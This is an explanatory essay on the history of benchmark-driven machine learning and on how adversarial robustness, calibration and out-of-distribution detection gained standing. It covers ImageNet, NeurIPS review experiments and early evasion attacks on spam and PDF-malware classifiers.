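# How adversarial robustness, calibration and out-of-distribution detection became accepted machine learning research

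## Benchmarks, leaderboards and three kinds of unreliability

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which engineers fit a program, or model, to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. A deep learning model can score well on a standard test and still fail once people rely on it. Three research topics address this kind of unreliability. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to handle inputs deliberately altered to cause errors. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognizing inputs of a kind that the model never met in training. All three had little standing among deep learning researchers in the early 2010s, but later became regular subjects at the field's main conferences. This change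 had much to do with how researchers measure progress and publish their work.

### Training sets, test sets and ImageNet

An image classifier takes a photograph and outputs one class from a fixed list, with a percentage for its confidence. Engineers train it on photographs that people have labelled, adjusting the model's internal numbers until its answers agree with the labels. A big enough network can memorise those photographs, so it may match their labels and still do badly on new ones. Engineers therefore hold back a second collection, the test set, and measure the finished model's test accuracy, which is the share of test photographs it classifies correctly.

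Using that score to predict how a model will do on new photographs requires some assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out three conditions that together justify the prediction, though weaker versions are sometimes enough. The conditions are that the test examples are independent of the model, which rules out training on them; that they are independent draws from the same distribution as the new data; and that there are enough of them. One can picture a distribution as a vast pool of photographs, with fixed proportions of dogs, lorries and dusk scenes, and the test set as a random scoop from it. The training set commonly comes from the same pool too. This last assumption usually gets little attention. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), for example, state it in a single sentence in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*.

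When the same-distribution assumption holds, an accuracy of 80% on 100,000 test photographs means that accuracy on the rest of the pool is within about a quarter of a percentage point of 80%. The test result guarantees nothing about photographs from a different pool. Researchers call a difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used on "distribution shift". Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that nobody can test the same-distribution assumption directly.

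The central test of this kind in the 2010s was ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images with an annual recognition contest that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers collected photographs from Flickr and other search engines and paid online workers to confirm what each one showed. The contest used 1,000 classes, including 120 breeds of dog. From 2012 it had about 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images for checking a model during development, and 100,000 test images. The organisers gathered the validation and test images by the same method and divided them at random, so the two sets were almost bound to match. They published the test images but kept the labels private, and teams sent their answers to a server for scoring.

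Each photograph had a single label, even when it showed several things. A picture labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, so a classifier could name a fruit that was there and still be marked wrong. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose label is among the model's five highest-ranked classes, while top-1 accuracy counts only the first. Papers often give the error instead, which is 100% minus the accuracy. In an example from Freiesleben and Zezulka, the guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan count as correct for a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer", while five sensible guesses that miss the exact breed count as a mistake. Russakovsky and colleagues found that top-1 error, top-5 error and a third measure, which penalised confusing two breeds less than confusing a dog with a ship, all ranked the contestants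 in the same order. From 2012 they used top-5 alone. Both accuracy measures depend on the order of a model's guesses and ignore how confident it was in them.

### From benchmark to leaderboard

A benchmark is a shared dataset with a fixed task and scoring method, which researchers use to compare methods. Freiesleben and Zezulka trace the practice to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, wanted to know whether the projects it paid for were making progress. Earlier grand promises about translation and vision had mostly gone unfulfilled. DARPA published training data for a narrow task and tested every team on data none of them had seen.

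A leaderboard is a public ranking of scores on a benchmark, and the best score so far is called the state of the art. On ImageNet, the winning top-5 error was 28.2% in 2010. In 2012 a University of Toronto team won with 16.4%, nearly ten percentage points ahead of the runner-up, using a deep network that came to be known as AlexNet. By 2015 the best reported figure was 3.57%.

Researchers also ranked models outside the annual contest. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, an influential 2014 entry, followed the usual practice of treating the validation set as the test set for most experiments and reserving the official server for a few. Anyone could test a model on the validation set and publish the result beside earlier ones. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt observes that statistical theory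 called for locking test sets in a vault, whereas machine learning researchers put them on the internet.

Years of testing models on the same test sets appears to have caused less overfitting than one would expect. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) examined more than one hundred Kaggle competitions, where entrants see a public ranking throughout but a separate test set, used once, decides the final order. They found little sign of substantial overfitting. Hardt adds that the ranking of models on ImageNet largely carries over to other image datasets, although their accuracies do not. A leaderboard was therefore a fair guide to which of two classifiers was more accurate, and it gave reviewers a number they could compare at a glance, but it did not measure whether either classifier was reliable in other respects.

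### A dog, a confident mistake and an X-ray

Suppose a classifier has a top-1 accuracy of 80% on the ImageNet test set. Somebody gives it a photograph of a dog, and it correctly outputs the breed. They then change the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the classifier outputs "ostrich".

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly and altered them almost invisibly. AlexNet labelled every altered image printed in the paper "ostrich". For each image, they searched for a very small change that would produce the answer they wanted, and they found one for every image they tried on every network they studied. Random noise is far less effective. On handwritten digits, noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of the answers right, while much smaller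 calculated changes left none right. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, define adversarial examples by such small, worst-case changes, and add that the network gives its wrong answers with high confidence.

The 80% accuracy does not show whether the classifier is vulnerable to adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that these examples sit in improbable pockets close to ordinary images, where random sampling rarely lands. A test set is a random sample, so it may contain no adversarial examples even if every one of the 80,000 photographs that the classifier got right has one nearby. Adversarial robustness is therefore a separate quantity, the accuracy that remains when an adversary may change each input within stated limits.

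A classifier might name the wrong breed for an ordinary, unaltered dog photograph with 99% confidence. That single error doesn't show that the classifier is poorly calibrated, because a well-calibrated classifier should be wrong once in every hundred answers it gives at 99%. Twenty errors in a hundred would indicate a problem. Guo and colleagues describe calibration the same way, saying that of 100 predictions at 80% confidence, 80 should be correct.

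Suppose two classifiers give identical answers to 100,000 test images and get 80% right, but one reports 80% confidence in every answer and the other 99%. Anyone who relies on the second classifier's confidence will expect one mistake in a hundred and get twenty. Engineers can change a real network's confidence in a similar way by rescaling it with a single number, the temperature, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that this does not affect classification accuracy. Improving accuracy does not guarantee reliable confidence either. Guo and colleagues compared a five-layer network of an older design with a modern 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The modern network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's average confidence roughly matched its accuracy.

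Finally, suppose someone gives the classifier a chest X-ray. None of its 1,000 classes is right, but the softmax, usually the last step of a neural network, converts the raw scores into percentages that add up to 100 across those classes, leaving no share for "none of these". The classifier must therefore choose a class, and may do so with high confidence. A safer system would recognise that the picture fits none of its classes and decline to answer.

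In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a network on CIFAR-100 that had a test error of 20.7%. Its confidence averaged 77% on images of pure random noise, higher than the 66% it averaged on the test images it got wrong. A classifier of handwritten digits averaged 91% on noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel wrote that classifiers often "fail silently" in this way. But they also found that confidence tended to be higher still on familiar images that the network got right, and that this gap was enough to identify many of the out-of-distribution images.

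The 80% accuracy score misses these failures for different reasons. Miscalibration could have been measured on the existing test set by anyone who kept the model's confidences, which are discarded when accuracy is calculated. A new scoring rule would not reveal the failures on altered dog pictures or the X-rays, because those images are not in the test set. Studying robustness required an attack and a limit on how much it could change an image, and studying unfamiliar inputs required a second dataset from another source. A researcher who took up any of the three problems had to persuade colleagues to accept a new measurement as well as a new method.

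### How the field publishes

Much of that persuading happens at conferences, which count for more than journals in machine learning. The main general conferences are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR) is the largest for work on images. NeurIPS (2026) also selected 88 papers from three journals for presentation at its December meeting, a small fraction of the programme.

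Most authors post a manuscript on arXiv, a public server for preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed), then submit it to a conference by a fixed deadline. Colleagues can read and build on it months before the conference decides whether to accept it. The current NeurIPS handbook (2026) allows nine pages of main text and requires authors to remove their names, so that authors and reviewers don't know each other's identities. It also permits named preprints online, so a curious reviewer can often find out who wrote a paper.

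Reviewers comment on the paper, the authors reply, and more senior researchers decide whether to accept it. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the main track received 21,575 valid submissions that year and accepted 5,290, or 24.52%. Individual decisions are noisy. In 2014 NeurIPS had two committees separately judge the same tenth of its submissions, and each committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. One rejected calibration paper is therefore poor evidence that reviewers disliked the topic, but a run of rejections over several years would be much better evidence.

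Workshops, the lower tier, are specialist meetings attached to a conference, usually lasting a day. NeurIPS (2026) chose 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals, judging each on its plan and organisers. Each workshop then generally issues its own call for papers. Workshops can accept papers on a subject years before the main track is receptive to it, though researchers give much less weight to a paper that has appeared only at a workshop.

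### Signs of legitimacy

A problem has legitimacy when researchers accept it as worth publishing on for its own sake, even if the work doesn't improve accuracy. Nobody can observe that attitude directly, but its clearest sign is a steady flow of main-track papers whose primary contribution is to the problem itself.

Calls for papers are another sign of acceptance, since a standing entry shows authors that the organisers expect work on a subject and will look for people able to review it. A missing entry is weaker evidence, because the organisers may only have tidied the headings. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) lists 21 topics, and none of them names robustness, calibration or safety. The nearest are broad headings such as "Generalization and multi-task learning" and "Socio-technical aspects of AI", and the organisers state that the list is not exhaustive.

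Awards and dedicated funding are also evidence of acceptance, but they need some caution. An award reflects the taste of a small committee in one year, and a funder may pay for work because the rest of the field neglects it. Use by people outside the specialty is stronger evidence because it is harder for specialists to arrange. When a team with no stake in calibration research builds a medical classifier and reports calibration alongside accuracy, the measure has become part of ordinary practice.

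The number of papers on a subject is the easiest sign of its acceptance to collect, but it can mislead because the whole field has grown. Twelve leading conferences in machine learning, vision, language and robotics published roughly 5,200 papers in 2016. NeurIPS alone accepted more than that in its main track in 2025. If a subject grows from 50 papers out of 5,000 to 200 out of 20,000, its count has quadrupled but its share is still 1%. Share of all papers is the better measure, although a boom in language models can shrink the share of everything else even if no reviewer has turned against robustness.

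## What reviewers rewarded during the ImageNet accuracy race

In 2014, a researcher who beat the best ImageNet score could expect any reviewer to understand the achievement at once. Someone who made a network's confidence more trustworthy had to explain why that mattered, and the paper's accuracy results would look much the same as before. Improving accuracy was the safer project because of a way of judging research that a funding agency had introduced in the 1980s for its own purposes.

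### A contest between speech recognisers

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) reconstruct the history from archives and 45 interviews, some with the officials who set up the first contests. They also count how often different methods appeared in 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018.

From the 1950s to the 1980s, AI researchers disagreed about what intelligence was and demonstrated their ideas on toy problems such as simplified chess positions. DARPA gave a few leading laboratories large grants with few conditions, and its managers often lacked the expertise to judge the results. According to a history DARPA commissioned, the managers looked for signs of nervousness in the speaker and watched how the other grant holders reacted.

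In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a contest. Teams would run their programs on recordings they had never heard, and whoever transcribed the most words correctly would win the grant. All teams had to share their methods. His colleague Charles Wayne organised the first round in 1987, and two teams entered. Carnegie Mellon University used a system built on hand-written rules, while BBN Technologies used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". The statistical system beat the rule-based one narrowly that year and easily the next, when five more teams joined.

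Everyone involved knew that counting correct words was a crude measure, since it gave trivial and crucial words equal weight. But two rounds of contests scored this way had settled a dispute that years of theoretical argument had not. Similar contests spread to language processing and computer vision, and researchers began to compare accuracies in their papers even when no grant depended on the results.

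Other qualities still counted for a while. Pat Langley, the first editor of the field's first journal, asked authors for theoretical and psychological evaluation as well as test results. Many papers plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which favoured methods that could learn from little data. Koch and Peterson conclude that state-of-the-art results eventually replaced theoretical novelty as what was necessary, though not sufficient, for acceptance at the major venues. Their count covers only published papers and cannot show what reviewers rejected, so they base this conclusion on interviews and documents.

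A paper did not strictly need a record score to succeed, but its authors took a greater risk without one. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) introduced a way to generate images by training two networks against each other, and did not claim that its images were better than those from existing methods. *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) quotes a reviewer who doubted that the 2014 paper was "quite strong enough for NIPS", as NeurIPS was then called. The conference accepted it anyway, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning.

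### Eight years of falling error

The ImageNet contest made that risk easy to see, because anyone who improved the score didn't have to argue that the result mattered. These are the winning top-5 errors in its classification task, for entries that used only the training images the organisers supplied.

| Year | Winning top-5 error | Improvement on the year before, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
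| 2010 | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 9.4 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 4.7 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.0 |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 3.1 |
| 2016 | 3.0% | 0.6 |
| 2017 | 2.3% | 0.7 |

Koch and Peterson put AlexNet's lead in 2012 at more than ten points. That is correct for a second version, trained on extra images, which had an error rate of 15.3% against the runner-up's 26.2%. AlexNet's design closely resembled that of LeNet, a network from 1989. The Toronto team's main innovation was to train it on graphics cards, which let them build a network with 60 million adjustable numbers. Other researchers concluded that they could raise accuracy with larger networks and more data. In Koch and Peterson's count, papers on neural networks surged from 2013, while the number on rival methods stayed roughly flat even though the field was growing rapidly.

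After 2012, the obvious plan for an ambitious student was to take the leading model, change one component and report the new score. Koch and Peterson call this "the safest career choice" in a field that equates significance with record accuracy. A principal scientist at Apple made a similar point about companies, telling them that adding data and computing power reliably brought improvement, whereas intellectual breakthroughs were unpredictable.

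Reviewers also had fewer other ways to judge papers than before. Nobody could prove much about why a very large network worked, and inspecting its millions of parameters didn't explain it either. Koch's related preprint, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes a loop in which benchmarks favoured deep learning for its accuracy, while deep learning's opacity made papers harder to assess in any other way.

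In 2017, 29 of the 38 competing teams had error rates below 5%, and the organisers ended the contest that year. Researchers kept comparing models on its validation set, where the differences were often a few tenths of a percentage point.

### How much a fifth of a percentage point is worth

Suppose the best published top-1 accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images is 80.0%, and a new paper reports 80.2%. The new model classified 100 more images correctly than the old one, 40,100 compared with 40,000.

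The score would have been slightly different on another 50,000 photographs from the same pool. The typical size of this variation is called the standard error, which is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for an accuracy *p* measured on *n* images. With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 50,000, the standard error is 0.18 percentage points, or about 89 images, and the gain is barely larger than that. If the authors had tested the two models on separate sets of photographs, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.25 points, and the apparent advance could easily be luck.

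In practice both models are tested on the same photographs, which makes the comparison more precise, because only the images that exactly one model gets right affect the gap between them. If there are 2,000 such images, and the new model is right on 1,050 and the old one on 950, the new model leads by 100. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about √2,000, or 45 images, so that lead is fairly convincing. If there are 5,000 such images and the split is 2,550 to 2,450, the lead is still 100, but the typical chance gap is 71, and two equally good models would differ by 100 or more about one time in six.

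A reader therefore needs the number of disagreements to judge the claim, but papers usually printed only the two totals, with the authors' own in bold. The calculation also ignores variation between training runs, since the same network trained from a different random start gets a slightly different score, and it doesn't account for authors who try many variants and publish the best. These omissions didn't matter for AlexNet because its lead was so large, but they mattered a good deal for many later, smaller gains, which papers reported in the same kind of table.

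A dispute in 2015 showed how much people cared about these margins. In May, Baidu, the Chinese search company, reported a top-5 error of 4.58%, ahead of Google's 4.82%, a difference of 240 images in a test set of 100,000. The ImageNet organisers allowed each team two submissions a week to their test server, so that nobody could tune a model to the hidden labels. In June they announced that a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions in under six months, including more than 40 within five days. They asked the team not to use the server or enter the contest for a year. Baidu apologised and later dismissed the team's leader.

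A team that submits 200 times has 200 chances at a lucky score. At an error rate near 4.6%, the standard error on 100,000 images is about 0.07 percentage points. If the 200 systems had been equally good and their mistakes unrelated, the best score would have been roughly 0.18 points better than the average, which is most of the gap. A team that adjusts each entry based on the last score can gain more than this, and the weekly limit existed to prevent that.

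### What authors claimed and which datasets they used

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) looked for the field's norms in what successful authors wrote about their own work. They read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and labelled more than 3,500 sentences with the qualities that the papers presented as desirable.

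Performance appeared in 96% of the papers. Generalization, meaning that a method works beyond the examples it learned from, appeared in 89%. Building on past work appeared in 88%, quantitative evidence in 85%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. Sixty-eight of the papers mentioned no societal need that the work might serve, and 98 mentioned no possible harm. Over the decade, the share of papers with at least one author at a company rose from 24% to 55%.

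Pairs of readers agreed on 87% of the sentence labels, but a stricter measure that allows for chance agreement showed only moderate consistency. The sampled years also fall on either side of the ImageNet race and miss its middle, and highly cited papers may not resemble ordinary ones. Still, authors write for reviewers, and nearly all the authors in this successful group chose to say that their method performed well. Such claims were already common in 2008, so the contest strengthened an existing norm.

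In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) studied which datasets researchers chose. They used Papers with Code, a website then run by Facebook's AI laboratory that linked papers to the datasets used in them. The analysis covers 43,140 papers from 2015 to 2020, according to a later summary, *Reduced, Reused, and Recycled* (Koch, 2023). The team sorted the papers into about 130 communities, each working on one task, and measured how unevenly each community spread its work across datasets. They used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 when researchers use every dataset equally and approaches 1 when nearly everyone uses the same one.

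Many research communities concentrated on a few datasets, increasingly so from 2015 onwards. About 12 institutions had created the datasets that accounted for at least half of all use. Researchers kept making new datasets for their own tasks, but their colleagues tended to prefer established ones from elsewhere. Koch gave several reasons in an AIhub interview, *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022). Good datasets can cost millions of dollars. An author may also need a famous dataset for the paper to seem legitimate, even when they know of a more suitable one.

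That last point is Koch's interpretation, since the study did not examine reviews. If it is correct, researchers studying unfamiliar inputs were at a particular disadvantage because they needed a second dataset. Language researchers were a partial exception. They created datasets more often than the other communities in the study and borrowed fewer, so heavy reliance on a few old datasets was not inevitable.

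### Two committees judge the same papers

Authors had another reason to want a result that every reviewer would read the same way, since reviewers often disagreed about everything else. In an experiment at the 2014 NIPS conference, the chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two committees review the same 170 submissions, drawn at random from 1,678. Four were dropped, and the committees disagreed about 43 of the remaining 166.

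In the 2014 NIPS experiment, each of the two committees rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted (49% and 50%). Committees that picked at random would have rejected about 74%. These rates come from the full table in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021), which shows that the committees accepted 43 and 44 papers, with 22 in common. The widely quoted figure of 57% is an earlier estimate from *The NIPS Experiment* (Price, 2014), a blog post written days after the conference. Price knew that there had been 43 disagreements but not how many papers each committee had accepted, and so assumed 37 or 38, in line with the target rate of 22.5%.

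Price also suggested a simple model in which reviewers reliably reject the weaker half of submissions and toss a coin for the rest. Under this model, reviewers would accept 25% of papers and disagree about 50% of the accepted ones, which fits the corrected numbers even better than it fit the original estimate.

To find where the disagreement came from, Cortes and Lawrence treated each score as the sum of three parts: the quality that all reviewers of the paper perceive, the individual reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and that reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. They fitted this model to about 6,000 scores and estimated the variances of the parts as 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Once the chairs had corrected for harshness, about half of the remaining variation was personal opinion. Scores correlated with citations seven years later among the rejected papers, but not significantly among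 the accepted ones, so reviewers seem to have been better at recognising weak work than at picking out the best.

The conference repeated the test in 2021 with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two committees disagreed on 23.0% of them. On average, each committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted. They agreed least on which papers to select for special presentations. One committee picked 29 and the other 25, with only three in common.

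Neither experiment sorted papers by type, so neither shows that reviewers favoured accuracy gains. Lotfi and colleagues argue that reviewers short of time give too much weight to whatever is easiest to check, such as a benchmark score. This is plausible and would explain why an author facing unpredictable reviews would want a record score in the paper, but it is an inference from research on reviewing in general.

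Cortes and Lawrence also warn against treating consistency as the goal. Two committees that chose papers by counting their references would agree perfectly and still choose badly. Some disagreement can help by preventing the same kind of paper from being rejected every time, but not if most reviewers share a preference for accuracy.

### Real progress and its price

A strong argument for benchmarks is that they let researchers compare papers with little effort and build on preprints without waiting for slower forms of judgement. Koch told AIhub that perhaps five graduate students might be able to evaluate a given paper in detail, by reading it closely and checking the code, whereas everyone else can use a benchmark to see where the paper stands.

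A benchmark is impartial in a way that expert opinion may not be. Neural networks had been out of fashion for about a decade when AlexNet entered the ImageNet contest. Reviewers who distrusted them could dispute an argument in their favour, but not a lead of nearly ten points on test images whose labels were hidden. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt accepts many criticisms of benchmarks, including that they favour large technology companies. But he calls their success in driving progress an undeniable fact, and regards ImageNet as inseparable from the deep learning revolution.

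Lotfi and colleagues accept the success but question how much of the credit belongs to benchmarks. In the late 1990s and 2000s a rival method, the support vector machine, did better on the benchmarks of the day, and most of the field moved to it. Neural networks could win on ImageNet in 2012 only because a few researchers had kept working on them through years of unimpressive scores. In their view, benchmarks are good for selecting among existing ideas but do little to support work on unproven ones. They concede that nobody can count the ideas researchers abandoned, but they point to a narrowing of the topics that AI researchers study, for which they think benchmarks are only partly responsible.

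Koch and Peterson call the outcome a "monoculture", after the farming of a single crop, which can be very productive but leaves little variety. Some leading researchers regretted the loss of variety at the time. When Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht accepted an award at NeurIPS in 2017, they compared deep learning to alchemy because its practitioners relied on trial and error and could not explain their results. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, objected that sticking with weaker methods because there is a theory to explain them is like looking for lost keys under a street light. Recht later compared the field to a huge parallel search in which researchers pursue goals that allow step-by-step improvement and ignore the others. If he is right, researchers would tend to neglect calibration or robustness until someone provided a score they could improve in small steps.

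A benchmark may also be an unreliable way to compare the ideas it covers. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) re-examined SuperGLUE, which ranked models by their average score on eight language tasks. The paper recalculated the ranking of about 55 models for every possible choice of tasks. The 70 possible sets of four tasks produced six different winners, and the order of the top three changed with almost every choice. A method can thus look superior partly because the chosen tasks happen to suit it.

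The result applies less directly to ImageNet, where the ranking of models largely carried over to other collections of photographs. But those collections set much the same task, which is to name the object in a picture. A different kind of test can reorder the models, as calibration did with Guo and colleagues' two networks. For ImageNet, the lottery was therefore in the earlier decision to rank models by accuracy.

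### When the instructions changed

In 2014, the scoring scale for NIPS reviewers specified how good a paper had to be to earn each score, but reviewers had to decide for themselves what kind of result was good. On that scale, which *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (2024) reproduces, a 10 meant a paper in the top 5% of those accepted, "a seminal paper for the ages", and a 9 meant one in the top 15%.

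Explicit warnings to reviewers came after the ImageNet contest had ended. In its guide for the 2021 conference, ICLR told reviewers that a lack of state-of-the-art results was not in itself grounds for rejection if a paper convincingly demonstrated new and relevant knowledge. In 2023 the organisers of ACL, the main conference on language processing, put "does not beat the state of the art" on a list of lazy reasons for rejection. Lotfi and colleagues cite *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal launched in 2022, as a venue that judges papers on correctness and significance and sets no threshold for novelty or benchmark gains. NeurIPS had by then opened a separate track for datasets and benchmarks, so that authors could publish a new benchmark without also having to achieve the best results on an existing one.

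Organisers seldom forbid something that nobody does, so these warnings are decent evidence that reviewers had been rejecting papers on such grounds, but weaker evidence that the practice stopped. In *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (ICML 2026), Diaz-Rodriguez was still asking reviewers not to reject papers mainly for lacking new state-of-the-art results. The paper also describes a "complexity premium", in which reviewers take large models and elaborate methods as signs of depth and undervalue small experiments that isolate a cause. It is an argument and doesn't count review decisions, but ICML's reviewers evidently considered the complaint worth publishing.

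Lotfi and colleagues propose a more formal remedy at the same conference. Organisers would score every submission under two or more systems, such as one favouring novelty and one favouring benchmark performance, and accept the top papers from each. They would choose partly at random among papers of nearly equal merit, so that a bias shared by many reviewers could not decide every close case.

Benchmarks have since multiplied, and many are poorly made. In *Measuring what matters*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences and judged that very few measured an ability rigorously. A record score on a badly designed test may be weak evidence of the ability named in its title, however many images or questions the test contains.

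Lotfi and colleagues see a deeper difficulty for safety research, which is that people disagree about what it means for a system to be safe or aligned with human values. Researchers who adopt the first convenient score may therefore improve the wrong thing. Image classification doesn't have this problem, because whether a photograph contains a bird has an answer that everyone can score models against. Adversarial robustness, calibration and out-of-distribution detection are also easier to score than safety, since anyone can compute the result once researchers have agreed on the terms of the test.

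## Adversarial examples from spam filters to thousands of papers

Deep learning papers about adversarial examples usually trace the subject to 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues got AlexNet to label a set of ordinary photographs "ostrich". In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) instead date it to 2004, with attacks on spam filters, and argue that deep learning researchers later rediscovered much that security researchers already knew. Biggio and Roli helped write some of the earlier papers, so they are not neutral. If they are right, the problem had been in print for nine years before deep learning researchers took it up, so its discovery alone cannot explain why it became popular.

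### Spam filters and infected PDFs

Many spam filters of the early 2000s used naive Bayes, a method that gives each word a number based on how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the numbers and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. Spammers soon learned to break up suspicious words with punctuation and to pad their messages with words common in legitimate mail.

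*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated this as a game between the filter and the spammer. If a message is 3 points over the threshold and each innocent word takes off half a point, the spammer needs to add six such words. More generally, each possible change has a cost and an effect on the total, and the spammer wants the cheapest set of changes that gets the message through. If that set costs more than the message is worth, the spammer gives up. Dalvi and colleagues worked out this best attack and built a filter that anticipated it. In their tests, this filter could greatly outperform an ordinary one.

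Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the earlier assumption that the spammer knew exactly how the filter worked. They supposed that the spammer could only send messages and see which ones arrived. Starting from one blocked message and one that had passed, their algorithm found a disguise that changed at most twice as many words as necessary. They tried it on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages and judged that it needed a reasonable number of test messages.

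These attacks worked on linear classifiers, in which each feature of the input has a fixed weight. Some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be safer, because the effect of changing one feature depends on all the others. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov, of the University of Tübingen, tested a nonlinear support vector machine for detecting malicious PDF files. The most aggressive evasion strategy they could think of worked on only 0.025% of the files, and they suspected that the classifier's nonlinearity was the reason.

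Biggio and Roli recall reading this and asking what would happen if somebody designed the attack for a nonlinear classifier. They needed the gradient, which gives how fast the classifier's score changes as each feature increases. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues, including Šrndić and Laskov, used it in an attack that repeatedly calculates the gradient and takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest, within a limit on the total change.

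The main experiment used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDFs. The classifiers counted keywords in each file's internal structure. The attacker could add keywords but not remove any, since removal might break the file. Five to ten additions were enough to get malicious files past a linear support vector machine almost every time. An attacker without access to the classifier's internals could train a substitute on 100 files, attack the substitute, and use the results against the real classifier with only slightly less success.

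Neural networks at first seemed much more robust. Their score was nearly flat far from the boundary between the two classes, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack stalled. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that pulled each malicious file towards the harmless ones, and the attack began to work on neural networks too. The networks' apparent robustness had therefore come from a weakness in the attack. Deep learning researchers later learned the same lesson from a series of broken defences.

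### What Szegedy and colleagues added

Szegedy and colleagues, most of them at Google or New York University, wanted to know what a deep network had learned, and weren't thinking about criminals. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make the network classify it differently. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected the background or the shape of the object to change. Instead, the changes were almost invisible.

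For each image *x*, they chose a wrong class and searched for the change *r* that minimised *c*|*r*| + loss(*x* + *r*). The loss is low when the network confidently gives the chosen class, and *c* controls how heavily the search penalises a large change. They tried different values of *c* to find a small change that still produced the chosen class. The attack was slow because their optimisation routine, L-BFGS, had to run the network many times for each image.

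They then tested the altered images on networks with different numbers of layers or units, and many of the images fooled those networks too. In a harder test, they split 60,000 handwritten digits into two halves and trained networks on each. Images made to fool a network trained on one half could still fool a network trained on the other, though much less often. Chance features of one training run therefore could not explain the weakness, and an attacker might exploit it without access to the target network.

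Biggio and Roli are right about the dates. Security researchers had attacked linear classifiers since 2004, and the Cagliari group had used gradients to attack neural networks, and substitute models to attack networks whose internals were hidden, before Szegedy and colleagues posted their preprint in December 2013. Researchers outside the group also give it credit. For example, Nicholas Carlini (2018), a security researcher who has broken many proposed defences, put the group's 2013 paper at the top of a reading list for newcomers. But a reader of the group's PDF experiments would hardly have guessed that the best image classifiers would fail on photographs that looked unaltered. Biggio and Roli themselves describe the two 2013 papers as parallel discoveries that started from different premises.

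The older work had also appeared in major machine learning venues. NIPS held a workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments in 2007, and a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning* followed. Even so, when Goodfellow and colleagues reviewed related work in December 2014, they discussed the paper by Szegedy and colleagues and two follow-up papers, but none of the research on spam or malware.

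### A reading group in November 2014

Eleven months after the preprint appeared, the statistician Cosma Shalizi presented it to a machine learning reading group at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2019 Shalizi put the slides online, with remarks from the audience, as *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*. The notes show only one group's reaction, but they date from before there was a standard account of the subject.

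Shalizi was struck that random noise reduced accuracy on the digits much less than smaller, calculated changes did. Shalizi found the paper's explanation, that the networks were unstable, "not very persuasive", and guessed instead that the networks were doing exactly what their designers had asked. Ten million training images leave enormous gaps in a space with so many dimensions, and nothing in the training rewards sensible behaviour in those gaps.

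Ryan Tibshirani, a statistician in the audience, wondered whether the effect was linked to stability, the study of how much a trained model changes when one training example changes. David Choi, also in the audience, asked whether any classifier might show the effect in very high dimensions. Most of the volume of a high-dimensional body lies close to its surface, so most images might lie close to a boundary between classes.

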